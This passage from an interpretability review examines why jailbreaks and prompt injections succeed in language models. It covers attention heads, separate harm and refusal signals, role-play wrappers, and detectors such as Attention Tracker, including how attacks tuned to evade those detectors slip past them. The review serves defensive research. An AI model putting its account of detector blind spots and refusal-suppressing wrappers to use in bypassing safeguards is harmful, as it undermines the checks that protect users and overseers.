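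The clearest negative result comes from *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026), which removed up to 20 of the heads that attended most to the system prompt in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model lost at most one of its 39 to 50 refusals.

### What could reconcile the results

Differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results, because studies of the same model, Llama 3 8B, also got conflicting results. Changing 8 of its heads produced 95% compliance in one study, while removing 20 did almost nothing in another. Models do differ somewhat, since Yin, Han and Li found a gap between Llama 3 and Llama 2 in their experiment.

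The type of intervention is a better-supported explanation for the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues compared flattening with shrinking directly and got very different results. Their weak results for shrinking resemble those of Deng and colleagues and fit the finding that a model can lose 20 heads and still refuse. The large effects from one to eight heads came from studies that changed what the heads wrote instead of removing it. Gautam and colleagues found that the strength of an intervention matters too, since removing certain heads made models comply less often while halving those heads' output did little. None of these studies applied every intervention to the same heads, so we can't say how much of the disagreement differences in intervention explain.

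There is also direct evidence that the selection rule affects which heads researchers find. In Llama 2, Sahara mostly finds heads in early layers, whereas Huang and colleagues find them in the middle and later layers. Both could be right if the early heads gather information that the later heads use to promote refusal, but none of these studies has traced such a path. Attention to the system prompt may have been a poor guide to which heads matter, but that is also conjecture. A fair test would compare removing the heads chosen by that attention with removing an equal number chosen by their effect, using the same model and removal method.

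Redundancy could explain why removing heads often does so little. Researchers have measured self-repair in factual recall and on sentences with two names, but these studies of refusal didn't check whether other heads took over. Huang and colleagues' training method shows that a model can learn to keep refusing even after losing many heads. Ordinary safety training might produce some of the same redundancy. To find out, researchers could remove the suspected heads while holding all the others at their original outputs, as Gong and colleagues did for the sentences with two names.

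Damage to a model's ordinary abilities can make the heads' effect on refusal look larger or smaller than it is. A damaged model may stop refusing because it has lost other abilities, which is a concern with the 91 heads that Yu and colleagues removed. Or it may write nonsense, which counts as a failed attack and hides the loss of refusal. Zhou and colleagues think this is why compliance stopped rising once they had flattened more than about three heads, although their tests of ordinary ability showed little damage. Yin, Han and Li read example answers, which were coherent, but left full tests to later work. Deng and colleagues tested a defence that amplified safety heads and counteracted continuation heads. It reduced Qwen2.5 7B's harmful answers from 36% to 9% on one collection, but it also lowered the model's instruction-following score from 72.5% to 61.6%. With random heads, the same procedure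 lowered that score to 65.1% and harmful answers only to 30%, so most of the damage came from the procedure itself, while the choice of heads accounted for most of the safety gain.

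## Did the model miss the harm, or recognise it and comply anyway?

Some attention heads keep carrying a harm signal while a jailbreak succeeds, so compliance alone doesn't show that a model missed the harm. Developers need to improve detection if the model did miss it, but if the model recognised the harm and complied anyway, they need to strengthen the link between detection and refusal.

An attention heatmap can't be used to determine whether a model missed the harm or recognised it and complied anyway. A model that attends little to the harmful words can still get information about them through other tokens, and a model has to process a request to carry it out, whether or not it recognises the harm. Researchers therefore look for separate internal signals of harm and refusal. When they say that a model "recognised" harm, they usually mean that its internal values differ between harmful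 and harmless requests, which is a weaker claim than the ordinary meaning of the word.

### Two signals at two positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's vectors at the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt. The second is one of the formatting tokens between the request and the reply. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests without these formatting tokens, which suggested that refusal often forms at those tokens.

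At each position, they checked whether the model's mistakes were closer to the cluster of harmful requests it refused or the cluster of harmless requests it answered.

| Mistake | At the end of the request | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request answered | Closer to the refused harmful requests | Closer to the answered harmless requests |
| Harmless request refused | Closer to the answered harmless requests | Closer to the refused harmful requests |

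For plain requests, the first position tracked whether the request was harmful, and the second tracked whether the model refused or complied. Some jailbreaks also weakened the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal strong. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the harm signal.

Zhao and colleagues used the difference between the clusters at the end of the request as a harm direction. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two directions did different things. They therefore appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

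The change to "Certainly" is good evidence, since a direction that only promoted refusal words wouldn't produce it. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because "No" is a refusal word. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may simply elicit such words. The model could then answer "No" whether or not its internal values represented harm.

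### What safety training changes

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of a model that carry each signal. The study covered 18 pairs of models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model and a version its developers had trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

Weng and colleagues trained one probe on each layer's attention output, summed over its heads, and another on its MLP output, to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. To measure refusal, they took the residual stream just before and just after each part added its output, and converted it into scores for the next token, as if it were the model's final vector:

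E(h) = log Σᵣ exp zᵣ(h) − log Σ꜀ exp z꜀(h)

Here z is a token's score computed from the vector h, the first sum covers tokens typical of refusals, and the second covers tokens typical of compliance. When a part of the model adds its output to h, the resulting change in E is that part's refusal writing. Suppose an MLP raises E from −1 to 3 on harmful requests and from −2 to −1.5 on harmless ones. Its refusal writing is 4 on harmful requests and 0.5 on harmless ones, so its harm-selective writing is the difference, 3.5. A part that raised E equally for all requests would have zero harm-selective writing.

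The harm probes did better on attention outputs than on MLP outputs in all 36 models, especially in early layers. They could already detect a harm signal in the base models, and further training didn't systematically improve it. Training did increase the MLPs' net refusal writing in all 18 pairs, but increased attention's in only 12. In every trained model, the MLPs wrote more than attention did.

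| Measure | Base models | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive MLP refusal writing from the last quarter of layers | 23% | 64% |
| Negative writing divided by positive writing, MLPs | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Negative writing divided by positive writing, attention | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| Writing of refusal words relative to control words, MLPs | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Writing of refusal words relative to control words, attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |

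The increase in strength is better established than the move to late layers. The main comparison used chat formatting for the trained models but not for the base models. When Weng and colleagues gave both versions of six pairs the same plain text, MLP refusal writing still rose in all six, but the share from the last quarter of layers rose in only two. The measure may also favour late layers, because it can miss an earlier signal that later layers have not yet turned into words.

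In six models that reason before they answer, a harm signal remained readable throughout the reasoning. The MLP layers' contribution to refusal stayed weak until the answer began, then rose sharply. A readable harm signal midway through the reasoning therefore doesn't mean the model is already writing a refusal.

### From attention outputs to later MLPs

Weng and colleagues tested the link between the two signals by activation patching, using 100 harmful requests with matched harmless ones. They copied the attention outputs of selected layers from each harmful run into the harmless run, at the last position before the reply. They then repeated the patch while holding selected later MLPs at their outputs from the untouched harmless run. If attention affected refusal through those MLPs, holding them fixed should remove much of the effect:

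share removed = (E_patched − E_held) / (E_patched − E_clean)

where E is the final refusal score in each run. The table shows how many of the 100 harmless requests each model refused, with reasoning turned off.

| Model | No change | Attention outputs copied | Copied, with later MLPs held | Share of the effect on E removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 | 64% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 39 | 14 | 65% |
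| Qwen3.5 9B | 29 | 29 | 31 | 19% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 | 82% |

In three of the four models, the copied outputs caused refusals mostly through later MLPs. Copying in the other direction, from harmless runs into harmful ones, affected behaviour less. Compliance rose from 4 to 22 requests in Gemma but only from 8 to 10 in Llama. With reasoning turned on, copying changed little in either direction.

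A matched control supports the role of the MLPs. On 50 new pairs, holding the MLPs fixed removed 27 to 83% of the effect in Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 4. Holding attention outputs fixed at the same layers removed at most 19%, and in two models it made the effect larger. In Gemma, holding a random selection of later MLPs fixed removed 74% of the effect, compared with 82% for the chosen ones, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect passes through later MLPs in general than that it passes through a few specific layers.

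Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, draw a stronger conclusion against attention. They worked with six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and pairs of prompts that differed by a few words, such as instructions for making a bomb or a cake. They replaced one part's output in the harmful run with its output from the harmless run and calculated

effect = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_patched − P_harmless|

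where each P is the full set of next-token probabilities and the bars stand for the total difference between two sets. If the difference is 1.2 before the patch and 1.05 after it, the effect is 0.15. That is roughly what they found for late MLPs in Qwen2.5 7B. Most attention blocks had an effect near zero, though patching the first one moved the probabilities further from the harmless run. They conclude that harmful output comes mainly from failures in the MLPs, not from where attention reads.

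Ganguli and Moraffah's experiment is too indirect to support that conclusion. It changed one block at a time, so other layers could have supplied the same information. Weng and colleagues' joint test changed several layers together. The measure also counts every difference in the next token, including whether the model is writing about bombs or cakes. In Ganguli and Moraffah's case study, the most likely token before the patch was "calor", which neither refuses nor complies. The prompts weren't jailbreaks either, so the near-zero effects are weak evidence about why a wrapper succeeds.

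### An attention output is not an attention pattern

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng and colleagues probed and copied attention outputs, which depend on the information the heads copy as well as on the attention weights. Their results therefore don't imply that a heatmap would show whether a model recognised harm, even though the title could suggest it. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to "bomb" in one prompt and 0.6 to "cake" in the matched one, with the other weights also equal. The heatmaps would be identical, but the outputs would differ because the value vectors differ. A probe could tell the outputs apart, and copying one into the other run could cause a refusal.

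To test the pattern itself, researchers would have to change the attention scores or weights and leave the values alone. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment that comes close to this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The model answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. The model's accuracy fell to 48% when a statement before the question suggested that the user would use the answer to cause harm.

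Anthropic examined features, which are patterns in a model's internal values that researchers associate with particular concepts. A "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, so the model had usually identified it. But the heads that normally copy the right option's letter no longer attended to it reliably. Anthropic linked this to a feature that is active when the model refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. This feature, when present in the heads' queries, lowered the attention scores of tokens whose keys contained harm features.

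Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, and so did suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. The second intervention changes where those heads attend, so it is good evidence that attention caused the wrong answers. The heads attended less to the right answer because the model had detected harm, but an analyst with only a heatmap might have concluded that the model had overlooked that answer.

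### Role-play wrappers that leave the harm signal in place

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, looked for both signals under four role-play wrappers. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. The average difference between the two groups' vectors served as the harm signal, which they measured at the request and at the formatting tokens that start the reply. Their score for what survives inside the wrapper is

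score = (δ · r) / ‖r‖²

where r is the average difference without the wrapper and δ is the difference with it. A score of 1 means that the signal keeps its full strength in the original direction, and 0 means that nothing remains in that direction. The table covers requests that the models refused without a wrapper, and gives averages over the last quarter of layers.

| Model | At the request, refusal lost | At the request, refusal kept | At the start of the reply, refusal lost | At the start of the reply, refusal kept |
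|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The harm signal at the request was strong whether or not the model refused. At the start of the reply it was weak in both cases, but when the wrapper had removed the refusal it was about half as strong as when the model refused, or less. This fits the separation that Zhao and colleagues found. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that part of the contrast between the two positions follows from the architecture, because wrapper text after the request can't change the vectors at the request. A weaker average difference also doesn't show how much information about harm a probe could still recover.

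To test whether the lost signal mattered, they added the missing difference, r − δ, to the vectors at the start of the reply. In Llama, at the best layer and strength, this restored refusal for every request under all four wrappers. In Qwen3 14B, which had refused none of 512 wrapped requests, adding the difference raised the refusal rate by 99.2 percentage points for a wrapper about a security exercise and by 0.2 points for one about a military briefing.

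The signal at the start of the reply had been almost equally weak under those two wrappers (0.06 and 0.05), so its weakness didn't predict whether restoring it would help. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the repair on the same requests they had used to compute it and report the best layer for each wrapper, so the successes may look better than they would on new requests. These choices are less likely to explain the failure, since the repair did almost nothing even at its best layer, though they tried only one strength in this model.

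Some edits also cause refusals without restoring sensitivity to harm. In a related experiment, the researchers shifted the vectors towards their average value from prompts without the fictional scenario. Refusals of the matched harmless requests rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

Attention outputs helped carry the effect of one scenario wrapper in Llama. Replacing the outputs of three heads with their outputs from the same prompt without the scenario lowered harmful compliance by 56 points, and doing the same with random groups of heads didn't reproduce this drop. Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the three heads distinguish instructions to act out a scenario from instructions to analyse it. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning also changed the results, so the heads' function remains unclear.

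### Wrappers that weaken the harm signal

Other jailbreaks do seem to weaken recognition. Weng and colleagues gave each prompt a harm score, based on probes of the model's attention outputs, and a refusal score, based on how strongly the model's MLPs wrote refusal. In three models, requests disguised by the ReNeLLM attack had the lowest harm scores and fairly low refusal scores, and this attack succeeded most often. Two other automated attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, left harm scores higher, but refusal scores were still low. The models may therefore have mostly missed the harm in the ReNeLLM requests, but recognised it in the PAIR and AutoDAN requests without refusing.

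*HARC* (2026) also finds different patterns for different attacks. One attack weakened the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact, while another suppressed both. For PAIR, however, *HARC* reports nearly the opposite of Weng and colleagues' result, with a negative harm signal and an active refusal signal in the prompt. PAIR searches for new wording, so the two studies may have tested different texts, and they also measured the signals differently. Knowing which attack was used is therefore not enough to tell whether the model missed the harm or recognised it and complied. In *HARC*, both signals recovered strongly under PAIR once the model was writing its reply, so even a model that seems to miss the harm in a prompt may recognise it later.

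Weng and colleagues also tested whether the two scores could help choose a repair. Their system, Sentinel, used the readings behind the scores to decide whether to add a reminder about safety, one about helpfulness, both or neither. They tested it in eight models, on jailbreaks that had worked and harmless requests that the models had refused.

| Reminder | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
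|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 89% |
| Always safety | 30% | 85% |
| Always helpfulness | 68% | 60% |
| Chosen from the harm readings | 40% | 74% |
| Chosen from the refusal readings | 37% | 67% |
| Chosen from both | 35% | 56% |

Using both kinds of reading worked better than using either alone, so each adds information that helps in choosing a remedy. Because the reminders change the prompt, this result doesn't show that the model's own refusals depend on the signals Sentinel reads.

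### What a probe can't establish

A probe shows that a vector contains information, not that the model uses it. Weng and colleagues could detect harm with probes in base models before any refusal training, when the models had not yet learned to use that information to refuse.

A probe that seems to detect harm may partly detect how a request ends. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) took harm readings at the last token of the request, one of the two positions that Zhao and colleagues used. The identity of that token explained the readings in 71 of 75 runs.

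Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared requests that a model should refuse for safety reasons with questions that it can't answer, such as ones about people who don't exist. They paired each with a closely matched version that the model could answer. In six models, probes trained only on the safety pairs could separate the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones with 80 to 86% accuracy. The unanswerable questions weren't dangerous, so the probes must have picked up something broader than harm, perhaps a general tendency to refuse. Son and colleagues took their readings at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that the vectors followed refusal.

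The position of a reading also matters because, as Kwon notes, an attack that supplies the opening of the reply doesn't change a harm reading taken from the prompt, so that reading can't explain what went wrong afterwards.

A low probe score is ambiguous too, because researchers usually train harm probes on plain requests, and a wrapper might move the same information into a direction that the probe doesn't measure. For an attack like ReNeLLM, they could train a new probe on harmful and harmless requests, all wrapped, and test it on held-out wrapped requests. If the new probe could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, the old probe's low score would not show that the model had missed the harm.

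## What attention can predict without explaining

A developer can block an attack without knowing why it works. A warning sign is enough if it appears before the model replies and rarely appears in ordinary prompts. Attention weights are a natural place to look for one, since the model already computes them as it reads the prompt. Detectors built on them can work very well, but their success does not show why a model fails.

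### How Attention Tracker works

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced a detector for prompt injection. Suppose a developer instructs a model to correct the grammar of a text, but the text itself contains an instruction to say whether it is spam. The researchers measured how much the last position of the prompt attended to the developer's instruction. In some heads, this attention fell sharply when the text contained an injected instruction, a drop they called the distraction effect.

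To find those heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and ran the model on each one with and without a simple injected instruction at the end. They kept a head if

μ_clean − 4σ_clean > μ_injected + 4σ_injected

where μ is the head's average attention to the developer's instruction and σ is the standard deviation. A head with averages of 0.60 and 0.10 passes if both standard deviations are 0.05, because 0.40 is greater than 0.30. It fails if they are 0.07, because 0.32 is less than 0.38. In Llama 3 8B, about 0.3% of the heads passed, or roughly three of 1,024. The detector averages the attention to the instruction over the chosen heads and flags a prompt if this average, called the focus score, is below a threshold.

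In five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.99 to 1.00 on one benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on another. Hung and colleagues also concluded that injections shift attention, "causing the model to prioritize the injected instruction". Their evidence was that the types of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the developer's instruction. This is a correlation across a handful of attack types, and they didn't change the attention itself.

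### Later tests of the detector

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's test of the detector on Gemma 2 9B, using injected emails generated by automated searches. The detector caught 87% of one type of attack and 69% of another, with a false alarm rate of up to 10%. If one email in 1,000 contained an injection, that rate could produce about 100 false alarms for every real attack. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks tuned to evade the detector escaped it 66% of the time on one benchmark and every time on another.

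The original results replicate on short prompts. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.97 on one of the original benchmarks. On AgentDojo, where the injected text appears in the output of an agent's tools, the average was 0.57, little better than guessing. The exact AgentDojo figure is uncertain because it is based on only 51 samples.

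Choosing new heads on AgentDojo data raised the average only to 0.62. A classifier that used every head, with weights learned from the same data, reached 0.94. In the one model whose weights Kawasaki and Lee examined, attention to the instruction rose under attack in about 42% of heads. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all such heads, because it is based on the assumption that an injection draws attention away from the instruction. AgentDojo prompts therefore seem to contain a usable attention signal, but it doesn't match the distraction effect.

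### Injections that are present and injections that work

Even a perfect detector of injected text may be a poor guide to which injections will succeed. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Attention Tracker on six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and it separated clean prompts from injected ones with an AUROC of 1.000 in every model. In one test, Qwen3 8B ignored 322 of 500 injections and would have completed its task, but the detector flagged all 322. When the developer's instructions included an explicit safety rule, the model ignored all 500, and the detector still flagged every one.

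Qin and colleagues trained two probes on the same attention measurements, one to recognise injected prompts and the other to predict whether the model would obey the injection. Among injected prompts, the first probe's score predicted obedience with an AUROC of 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the second.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared Attention Tracker with PIShield, a probe trained on the residual stream to recognise injected prompts. The table shows how well each detector separated injected prompts from 1,000 harmless ones, both when the model followed the injection and when it didn't.

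| Detector | Qwen3.6 35B, followed | Qwen3.6 35B, not followed | Gemma 4 26B, followed | Gemma 4 26B, not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Across all the injections in Qwen, the two detectors had almost identical AUROCs, 0.794 and 0.793, so these overall scores hide their opposite strengths. Gupta and Tembey suggest that Attention Tracker does well on successful injections because a model has to take information from the injected text to follow it. This is plausible, but the successful and failed injections also differed in wording, length and source, and the researchers had replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that worked. They call for causal interventions to settle the question.

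### Reading attention at a fixed position

Luo and colleagues studied the same gap in jailbreaks, asking whether a score that separates harmful requests from harmless ones can also predict which jailbreaks will succeed.

A score based on attention to the request is hard to compare between plain and wrapped prompts. The wrapper may change the request's position and the text around it, so a lower score may mean that the model is processing the request differently, or only that attention was measured at a different place. Luo and colleagues therefore inserted three learned vectors, which act like extra tokens, at a fixed place in the system prompt. They measured how much attention the last position gave to these vectors in 20 heads. A classifier trained on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts turned the measurements into a harm score between 0 and 1.

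A fixed position doesn't remove the competition for attention. Wrappers lowered the total attention to the system prompt from 0.383 to 0.225. The main result held when the researchers divided their measurements by this total, so dilution alone doesn't explain it.

They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and ran each one both plain and inside one of five kinds of wrapper. The harmful and harmless requests got the same wrappers, so the classifier couldn't use a wrapper as a clue to harm. Another of their experiments shows why this matters. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, so that the text looked scrambled, the harm score had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. A simple statistic about the mix of characters did better, at 0.997 or above, without using a language model. When they encoded the harmless prompts too, the harm score's AUROC fell to about 0.5.

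Llama 3.1 8B answered the requests without the inserted vectors, and a guard model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Measure | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | 5% | 27% |
| AUROC for harmful against harmless requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC for successful against failed harmful requests | 0.128 | 0.220 |

Wrapping made the harmful requests more dangerous but lowered their average classifier score by about 0.22, which made them appear safer. The average score for harmless requests rose by about 0.03.

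An AUROC of 0.220 is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the score tended to rank successful jailbreaks below failed ones, the opposite of what a filter should do. The ranking was also reversed for plain requests, so the wrappers don't seem to have caused the reversal, though only five plain requests succeeded.

### What the reversal does to a filter

Suppose a developer blocks every prompt whose harm score is above a threshold, chosen so that about 5% of harmless prompts are blocked by mistake. The actual rate in this experiment was 5.7%. For the 100 wrapped harmful requests, the results were:

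| Attempts | Blocked | Let through | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 that would have failed | 31 | 42 | 42.5% |
| 27 that would have succeeded | 4 | 23 | 14.8% |

Without the filter, 27% of these requests led to harmful answers. Of the 65 that passed the filter, 23 did (35%), so within this group, passing the filter was associated with a higher risk of a harmful answer.

The filter reduced the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23, whereas blocking prompts at random with the same false alarm rate would have prevented only one or two. But most of the attempts it blocked would have failed anyway. A looser threshold, with a false alarm rate of 11.1%, blocked 80.8% of the failed attempts and 29.6% of the successful ones.

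Luo and colleagues conclude that a score needs separate evidence for each use. A score is valid for intent if it ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, and for outcome if it ranks the requests a particular model will answer above those it won't. A decision threshold is valid if its error rates hold up on new prompts. On WildJailbreak, a more varied collection of prompts, the harm score still had an AUROC of 0.850 for intent. But a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate on familiar prompts caught only 3% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, compared with 25% for a threshold fitted to WildJailbreak.

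### The same measurements with a different label

Luo and colleagues then trained a new classifier on the same internal measurements, using the model's answers as labels instead of whether the requests were harmful. It predicted success on unseen wrapped harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.930. The information needed to predict success was therefore available before the model replied, but the original classifier had been trained to predict whether requests were harmful.

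The new classifier scored 0.156 higher than a comparison method that was given each kind of wrapper's success rate, and it still reached 0.875 on kinds of wrapper left out of its training. It therefore seems to have learned more than which wrappers tend to work. On WildJailbreak its AUROC was lower, at 0.725, but still above the 0.651 of a classifier that used only the words of the prompt.

The labels also depend on the judge. Qwen3 14B labeled only 14 of the 27 answers that Llama Guard had labeled harmful as harmful. With Qwen3 14B's labels, the new classifier's AUROC was 0.883, and the researchers could no longer tell whether it had learned anything beyond the wrappers' success rates. The original harm score's AUROC for predicting success was 0.220 with either judge's labels.

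### How far the reversal holds

To test whether the reversal was specific to Llama, Luo and colleagues computed harm scores in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and compared each model's scores with the answers of all three. The AUROC for success was clearly below 0.5 in six of the nine combinations and clearly above it in none. When each model's scores were compared with its own answers, the AUROC was 0.220 for Llama, 0.470 for Mistral and 0.078 for Qwen. Mistral's results provide little evidence about wrappers, because it gave harmful answers to 68% of the plain requests and 70% of the wrapped ones. Qwen gave only ten harmful answers to wrapped requests.

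They also tested seven established attacks on Llama with both judges. Six of the 14 AUROCs were clearly below 0.5, and again none was clearly above. Two of the automated searches had AUROCs between 0.19 and 0.26 under both judges. For an attack that fills the prompt with example dialogues, the AUROC was close to 0.5, so the score was uninformative rather than reversed. Combining the results for models and attacks gave an AUROC of 0.313, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.212 to 0.422. The 23 results share 200 requests, so they provide about as much information as only two or three independent experiments.

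The reversal also appeared when the researchers measured attention to the system prompt without inserting any vectors, and when they measured how strongly the model favoured refusal words. None of these measurements reproduces Attention Tracker, so the audit doesn't show that it would rank jailbreaks in the wrong order.

Gupta and Tembey's results suggest that attention scores don't generally do worse on successful attacks. Attention Tracker gave stronger warnings for successful injections than for failed ones, while PIShield, which doesn't use attention weights, did the opposite. PIShield and the harm score of Luo and colleagues were both trained to recognise suspicious prompts. A prompt that is easy to recognise as an attack may also be easy for the model to resist, which could explain why both did worse on successful attacks. However, the two studies covered different attacks and models,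 and neither tested this explanation.

### Why a good predictor may not be a cause

The classifier with an AUROC of 0.930 is an unusually clear example of attention predicting an outcome without causing it. The classifier used attention to three inserted vectors that were absent when the model wrote the answers, so this attention can't have caused the answers. It must have reflected something else about how the model processed each prompt, but we can't tell what from the classifier's accuracy.

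Looking at individual heads doesn't solve this problem. Across Llama's 1,024 heads, Luo and colleagues found that the better a head's attention distinguished harmful from harmless requests, the worse it ranked successful jailbreaks, with a rank correlation of −0.85. Data they simulated without any specialisation among heads gave an average correlation of −0.71, so they don't conclude that some heads recognise harm while others determine compliance.

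Detectors also use heads chosen for prediction. Hung and colleagues kept heads because their attention differed between clean and injected prompts, so a difference in those heads on similar prompts isn't evidence that they control the answer. Qin and colleagues' sparse probes can leave out a head when another provides the same information, even if the model relies on both. By contrast, Yin, Han and Li changed the outputs of the heads they had identified and observed the effect on compliance.

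Attacks designed to evade a detector provide some evidence about whether the pattern it detects is necessary for an attack to succeed. When Qin and colleagues tuned injections against the probe that predicts obedience, Qwen3 8B obeyed 45 of 50, and their defence missed 12 of those 45. Injections can therefore succeed without the attention pattern that the probe had learned to associate with obedience.

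## What evidence a diagnosis should supply

A diagnosis, unlike a detector, makes a claim about a cause. Several researchers have proposed standards for causal claims about a model's internals. These standards all apply to attention, though none is specific to it.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to adopt a practice from economics, where authors who claim a causal effect state the conditions under which their data would reveal it. Researchers would say in the abstract whether their claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. They would list their assumptions in a separate section of the main text. For each core assumption, they would report a test, or at least say what finding would count against it, and explain what happens to the conclusion if the assumption fails.

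Suppose a researcher blocks a few heads from attending to a harmful request, sees the model comply, and concludes that a role-play scene works by drawing those heads' attention away from the request. That conclusion depends on three assumptions, which the researcher can test. The block must work by removing information rather than by shifting attention to other tokens, the scene must lower attention in the same heads by a similar amount, and the measure of compliance must exclude incoherent replies. If the scene doesn't change those heads' attention to the request, the experiment doesn't explain how the scene works, though it is still evidence about what the heads do.

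Lin and Liu looked for stated assumptions in ten interpretability papers. None had a section on assumptions, six discussed some assumptions informally, and four stated none. Five treated a measure such as the effect of an ablation as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is.

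In their second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers and, as in the first audit, recorded no section on assumptions. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show what sections the main text has, so this result adds very little. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed any assumptions was also low, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Depending on how the disagreements were resolved, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a validation measure in place of an assumption.

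Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the method supported. Language models coded the claims, and their agreement on wording fell below the level the researchers had set in advance. When one model repeated the coding with a fixed prompt, the share of claims it placed in this group fell from 53.5% to 41.9%. Under the coding rules, inspecting attention weights provides only correlational evidence, two levels below the evidence needed to claim that a head "performs" a task.

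Nobody can judge a causal claim without knowing its assumptions, so the case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu recognise that authors might respond with boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for assumptions that could fail.

### Defining the number and its margin of error

A result such as "patching restored 60% of refusals" depends on which prompts and interventions the researcher tried, and on when the researcher stopped. Certified Interventional Fidelity, the framework that Asiaee proposes, makes these choices explicit. The researcher declares a score between 0 and 1, the inputs that the claim covers, and the interventions it covers. The quantity to estimate is then the average

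θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where X is a random input from the declared set, I is a random intervention from the declared set, and Y is the score.

The result can depend on the choice of interventions. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a network that reads handwritten digits. The simplified version matched the original 99% of the time when the interventions swapped about a tenth of its internal values between two images, but only 69% of the time when they swapped about half. Similarly, a claim about halving the attention to a request differs from a claim about blocking it completely.

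If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured average is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one. For 100 tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is 14 percentage points either way. The guarantee no longer holds if the researcher watches the results and stops when they look good, because every look gives chance another opportunity. Asiaee therefore spreads δ over all possible stopping points, allotting 6δ/(π²n²) to the look after n tests. These shares add up to δ, so the bounds hold at every look, but after 100 tests the margin is 26 points instead of 14.

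A more efficient version uses imaginary bets. For each possible value of θ, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each test that this value is wrong. If the value is right, the chance that the money ever grows 20-fold is at most 5%, so the researcher can rule out any value for which the money grows that much. This method needs few tests when the scores vary little. In GPT-2 Small, on the sentences with two names, Asiaee needed 102 tests to establish that restoring 13 heads recovered at least 90% of the behaviour, compared with 1,875 using the simpler bounds.

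Searching through many heads also widens the margin. A researcher who scans all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B and reports the best one can correct for the search by dividing δ by 1,024. With 100 tests per head, fixed in advance, the margin grows from 14 to 23 points. As Asiaee acknowledges, none of these bounds establishes that the score measures the right thing. A patch that works through a dormant pathway could meet them as easily as one that works through the model's usual mechanism.

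### Evidence for each claim

| Claim | Evidence to supply | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern differs when the model fails | Attention weights for answered and refused requests inside the same wrapper | A drop that any added text would cause |
| The difference predicts compliance | Predictions for new requests and wrappers, compared with the model's actual answers | Heads and thresholds that fit only the original data |
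| The difference causes compliance | An intervention on the pattern, with a matched control, a test on ordinary questions and a check for self-repair | General damage, and heads that make up for one another |
| Restoring the pattern repairs the model | Tests on new requests, wrappers and models, including harmless requests that sound harmful | A repair that works only on familiar prompts, or makes the model refuse too much |

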